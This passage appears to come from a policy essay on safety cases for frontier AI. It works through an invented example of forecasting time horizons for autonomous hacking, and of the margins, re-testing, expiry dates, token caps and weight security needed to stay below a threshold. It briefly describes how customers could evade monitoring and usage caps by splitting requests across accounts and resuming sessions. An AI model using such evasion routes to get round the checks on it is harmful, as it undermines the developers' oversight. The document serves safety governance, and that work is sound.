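A fixed number also doesn't have to be permanent. Stelling and colleagues quote a provision in Google DeepMind's framework that lets the company test more often, or change the level that triggers an alert, if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. They also criticise the framework for not explaining how the company chose that buffer. A company could publish the number and the reasons for it, review it once a year, and apply any reduction only to runs it has not yet planned. That would preserve most of the protection against bargaining.

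### A worked example

In an invented example, a company's threshold for autonomous hacking is a time horizon of 40 hours. Its forecasters expect the planned model to reach 6 hours on release day with a small token budget. The company's policy requires a fivefold margin in training compute.

To compare the margin with the threshold, the company has to convert compute into hours:

adjusted horizon = 6 × 5ˢ

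The exponent s is the slope, or how strongly the horizon responds to compute. If the horizon rises in proportion to compute, s is 1 and the adjusted horizon is 30 hours. If it rises with the square root of compute, s is 0.5 and the adjusted horizon is about 13 hours.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a simple model of why a power law like this might hold. If a task consists of n independent steps and an AI fails each with probability ε, it completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Its horizon, the number of steps it can complete half the time, is then about 0.69/ε. Halving the error rate from 1% to 0.5% therefore doubles the horizon from 69 steps to 138. If the error rate falls as a power of training compute, the horizon rises as the same power.

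The best estimate of the slope, about 0.45, comes from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025). The paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used nearly the same methods at every size. A single slope fitted both families well over a roughly 10,000-fold range of compute, although the largest models gained somewhat less than the line predicted. The evidence is thin, because the researchers measured the Llama horizons less carefully than METR usually does and inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks.

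The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* reports a slope of 0.69 across models from several developers, and 0.51 for four GPT models alone. Both figures include improvements in training methods as well as compute. A compute-equivalent gain leaves those improvements out, so the lower slope seems more suitable. A commenter on the post warned that slopes from the years when pre-training dominated may not hold once reinforcement learning uses a similar amount of compute.

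| Assumed slope | Basis | Horizon with a fivefold compute margin | Compute gain needed to reach 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horizon proportional to compute | 30 hours | 6.7 times |
| 0.69 | The forum post, all models | 18 hours | 15 times |
| 0.5 | Square root of compute | 13 hours | 44 times |
| 0.45 | Whitfill and colleagues | 12 hours | 65 times |

The lower slopes leave the model further below 40 hours, but they also mean that the fivefold margin covers less improvement. With the square-root slope, it covers only a 2.2-fold rise in the horizon. If a new scaffold tripled the horizon, the model would reach 18 hours, well beyond the 13 the margin covers.

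Measurement error alone could use up a margin of that size. When METR (2026) estimated Opus 4.5's horizon, the top of its confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. If the 6-hour forecast were as uncertain as that, its upper end would be about 14 hours, even without any improvement to the model.

The forecast also assumes a small token budget. If a larger budget raised the planned model's horizon about sevenfold, as it did for the most capable models in AISI's hacking tests, the model would reach 42 hours. It would then exceed the threshold without any new method, even though the company would have passed its own rule at every slope in the table.

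METR's protocol would expose this problem because it gives the model a budget of at least twice what a person would charge for the task. For a 40-hour task at $100 an hour, the model could spend $8,000, compared with about $10 for an average attempt in AISI's tests. A company that wants to compare a forecast with a 40-hour threshold should therefore forecast the horizon at a much larger budget, then add a margin for any gains that budget does not include. Multiplying the sevenfold budget effect by the full fivefold compute margin could count some gains twice, because many of the enhancements that compute margins cover also work by using more compute at inference.

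### How long would the margin last?

Suppose the 30-hour figure correctly describes the best elicitation available on release day, and that new methods then double the horizon each year. The model reaches 40 hours after

12 × log₂(40/30) ≈ 5 months

If the release-day figure is 13 hours, the same calculation gives about 19 months. If it is 42 hours, the case has failed before release.

The answer also depends on what the margin is for. A company might say that 6 hours already reflects the best elicitation at release, and that the whole fivefold margin is for later methods. The model would then take about 33 months to reach 40 hours. The company could justify saying that the same forecast and margin will last five months or almost three years, so a safety case has to specify which gains the margin covers and until when.

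The yearly doubling is only an assumption, because forecasters have very little data on how fast one set of weights improves.

### Separate margins for each threat and form of access

A company could instead set a margin for each combination of threat and access. The table continues the invented example, with the same 40-hour threshold for every threat. It assumes that later methods double the horizon each year and that this gain multiplies the gain from larger budgets.

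| Threat and access | Gain from larger budgets | Gain from later methods | Total margin | Highest forecast allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking by customers, with an effective token cap | None | 2 times in one year | 2 times | 20 hours |
| Laboratory planning by customers, with no cap | 1.5 times | 2 times in one year | 3 times | 13 hours |
| Hacking by customers, with no cap | 7 times | 2 times in one year | 14 times | 2.9 hours |
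| Hacking with stolen weights | 7 times | 8 times in three years | 56 times | 43 minutes |

The 6-hour forecast passes the first two rows and fails the others. These separate results are more useful to a board than a single pass or fail, because they show that the decision depends on whether the token cap works and whether the company can prevent theft.

To justify such a table, a developer would need to measure, on several old models, how much capability each kind of user could later add for each threat. Such experiments are rare. With a dozen combinations of threat and access, each margin might be based on only one or two models, and the developer would have to defend all twelve. The developer could also put a threat in the wrong category. For example, it might treat laboratory planning as work the model can't check, and someone might later connect the model to a good simulator.

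### Stating a probability

Instead of applying a multiplier, a forecaster can give a probability distribution for the highest horizon anyone will reach with the model during a stated period. The company can then require that a chosen percentile of that distribution stay below the threshold. A board can use the distribution to see how likely the model is to cross the threshold, which it can't learn from a multiplier.

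In the invented case, suppose the median forecast for the first year is 15 hours and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of two. The 90th percentile is then about 36 hours and the 95th about 47, with an 8% chance of passing 40 hours. The company could start the run under a 90th-percentile rule but not under a 95th-percentile rule. If one standard deviation is a factor of 2.5 instead, the 90th percentile rises to 48 hours and the run fails both rules. People who would have bargained over the margin can therefore bargain over the percentile and the spread instead.

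Using a probability distribution instead of a fixed margin helps most when combining several uncertain gains. Suppose three kinds of gain each have a 95th percentile three times their median. Multiplying the three cautious values gives an allowance of 27 times the combined median. If the gains are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of the total is 3^√3, or about 6.7, times the combined median, because all three are unlikely to be unusually large together. But if one discovery would increase all three, as reasoning training might, the 95th percentile moves back towards 27 times the median.

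A distribution can also allow for errors that make a model look too capable. According to METR (2026), correcting for uncertainty about how long people take on its tasks might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. The same correction might raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. A fixed margin raises every estimate, whichever success rate the threshold uses.

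This approach needs a record of earlier forecasts that shows how often the eventual result passed each percentile. The available examples aren't encouraging. In November 2025, AISI estimated that hacking horizons were doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. The next two leading models then exceeded both trends. Leaving out any one of the earlier models had only moved the 4.7-month estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the uncertainty within the old data gave little indication that new models would exceed the trend.

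A safety case may need 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold. If the confidence interval includes the threshold, METR's protocol suggests that the evaluator either repeat all the tasks until the interval no longer includes it, correcting for the decision to stop early, or treat the model as above the threshold. Repeating the tasks reduces error from chance differences between runs, but not uncertainty about elicitation methods that nobody has invented yet.

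### Re-testing and expiry dates

A developer that keeps testing its model needs a smaller margin, because the margin only has to cover gains made before the developer can detect them and respond. If later methods double the horizon each year, and the developer tests every three months and needs another month to finish testing and act, the horizon can rise by a factor of 2^(4/12), or 1.26, before the developer responds. With yearly tests, the factor is 2.1.

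Davidson and colleagues similarly argue that a developer can monitor its hosted model's inputs and outputs, then remove features or limit how often a customer can use the model if someone is making it dangerous. The developer needs evidence that the monitoring works, such as an exercise in which a hired team tries to build a dangerous agent on the service without being noticed. A customer can run a scaffold on private machines and spread its requests over several accounts, so the developer may see only requests that look harmless on their own.

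Re-testing works well for gradual gains but badly for sudden ones. If someone publishes a method that quadruples the model's horizon the day after a test, customers can use it for three months before the next test. Re-testing also needs tests that can measure the threshold. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so those tasks couldn't have distinguished a 30-hour model from a 50-hour one. Testing a model also takes at least one or two weeks, and METR's limited capacity leaves some notable models untested.

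For a planned model, re-testing is only a promise by the developer, so a pre-training case should give the test dates, the result that would lead to restrictions, and the people with authority to impose them. The developer can also test partly trained versions and pause if they are more capable than forecast. This lets the board decide again before the final weights exist, although a partly trained model's capabilities are hard to elicit well and its weights are already worth stealing.

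An expiry date requires the developer to justify its safety case again. *Safety cases for frontier AI* sketches a case whose margin covers one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, along with additional training that uses over 10% of the pre-training compute. Once gains use up that margin, the developer has to prepare a new case. The paper also suggests updating the case after events such as a significant enhancement or the discovery of a new way around the model's safeguards.

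If the model's horizon doubles every year and the threshold is 40 hours, a one-year case requires a horizon of no more than 20 hours on release day, and a two-year case requires no more than 10. To choose the case's end date, the developer needs a defensible upper estimate of how fast its model will improve. An unexpected method can make that date too late, so the case also needs rules for ending early.

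An expiry date can fail for commercial reasons too. By then the model may have millions of users, and the company will want to renew the case even if the evidence has weakened. A safer rule is that access automatically stops or shrinks unless an independent reviewer accepts a new case.

### Limiting what users can do

The remaining approach is to reduce the gains instead of estimating them. In the worked example, a cap that held token use to the small budget would prevent the sevenfold gain from 6 hours to 42. Turning off fine-tuning would remove another source of improvement, and keeping the weights secure would remove most of the rest.

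A token cap has to be strict to make much difference. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget added about as much as the one before, so halving a 50-million-token limit removes only the gain from the last doubling. A limit on each conversation may also be easy to avoid, because a customer can have the agent save its notes and files and continue in a new session.

A safety case that relies on a cap therefore needs tests in which skilled people try to get around the cap, using several accounts and resumed sessions. The developer also has to keep the cap in place when customers with long, legitimate jobs ask for more. If it sells them larger budgets, the safety case no longer describes the model as customers use it.

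Limits on fine-tuning need similar tests, because customers can still improve prompts and scaffolds or train their own models on the original model's outputs. Those models would remain even if the original were later withdrawn.

### When nobody can withdraw the model

Re-testing works only while the developer controls the model, as Redwood Research points out, and so do expiry dates and budget caps. Once other people hold the weights, the developer can still test its own copy and find that new methods have made the model dangerous, but it can't do anything about the other copies.

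*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for US regulators to approve frontier models, compares withdrawing a model to grounding an aircraft. In January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded about 171 Boeing 737-9 MAX aircraft pending inspection. Regulators can find and ground every aircraft, but they can't withdraw stolen weights this way because a thief can copy them without anyone knowing.

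*Certified Safe* also points out that thieves can take a model before anyone has used it, and that even large investments in security may not stop the best-resourced attackers, such as states. It therefore argues for approval before training.

If nobody can recall a copy of the weights, a larger margin lasts longer but may still run out while the copy exists. If later methods kept doubling the horizon each year, a fivefold margin would last 2.3 years and a fiftyfold margin 5.6 years. The developer would therefore also need evidence that the danger will stop growing or stop mattering before the margin runs out. Plausible reasons are that gains on one model may level off, defences may improve, or stronger models may become freely available and make the stolen copy less useful.

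The alternative is to argue that theft is very unlikely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of theft is 5%, the chance that a stolen copy crosses the threshold while it is still useful is 50%, and the chance that such a copy causes a catastrophe is 10%. The overall risk is then 0.25%. METR's example of an acceptable risk for one scale-up was below 0.1%. To meet it, the company would have to reduce the chance of theft to below 2%, or plan a less capable model so that a stolen copy is less likely to cross the threshold. A better estimate of what customers can add through the company's own service would not reduce this risk.

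The security therefore has to be in place before the run starts, and it has to match what a thief could get the model to do as well as what the model can do at release. If the company can't provide that security, it can delay or shrink the run, but it can't rely on restricting the model later.

Publishing the weights is different because the developer chooses when to do it. It can train under a case that assumes secure weights, test the finished model with its best fine-tuning methods, and then write a separate case for publication. In that second case, the developer still has to forecast what outsiders will add over the years, but it can start from a measured capability instead of a predicted one. If it commits to open release before training, it loses that advantage, and its pre-training case has to justify irreversible public access to an untested model.
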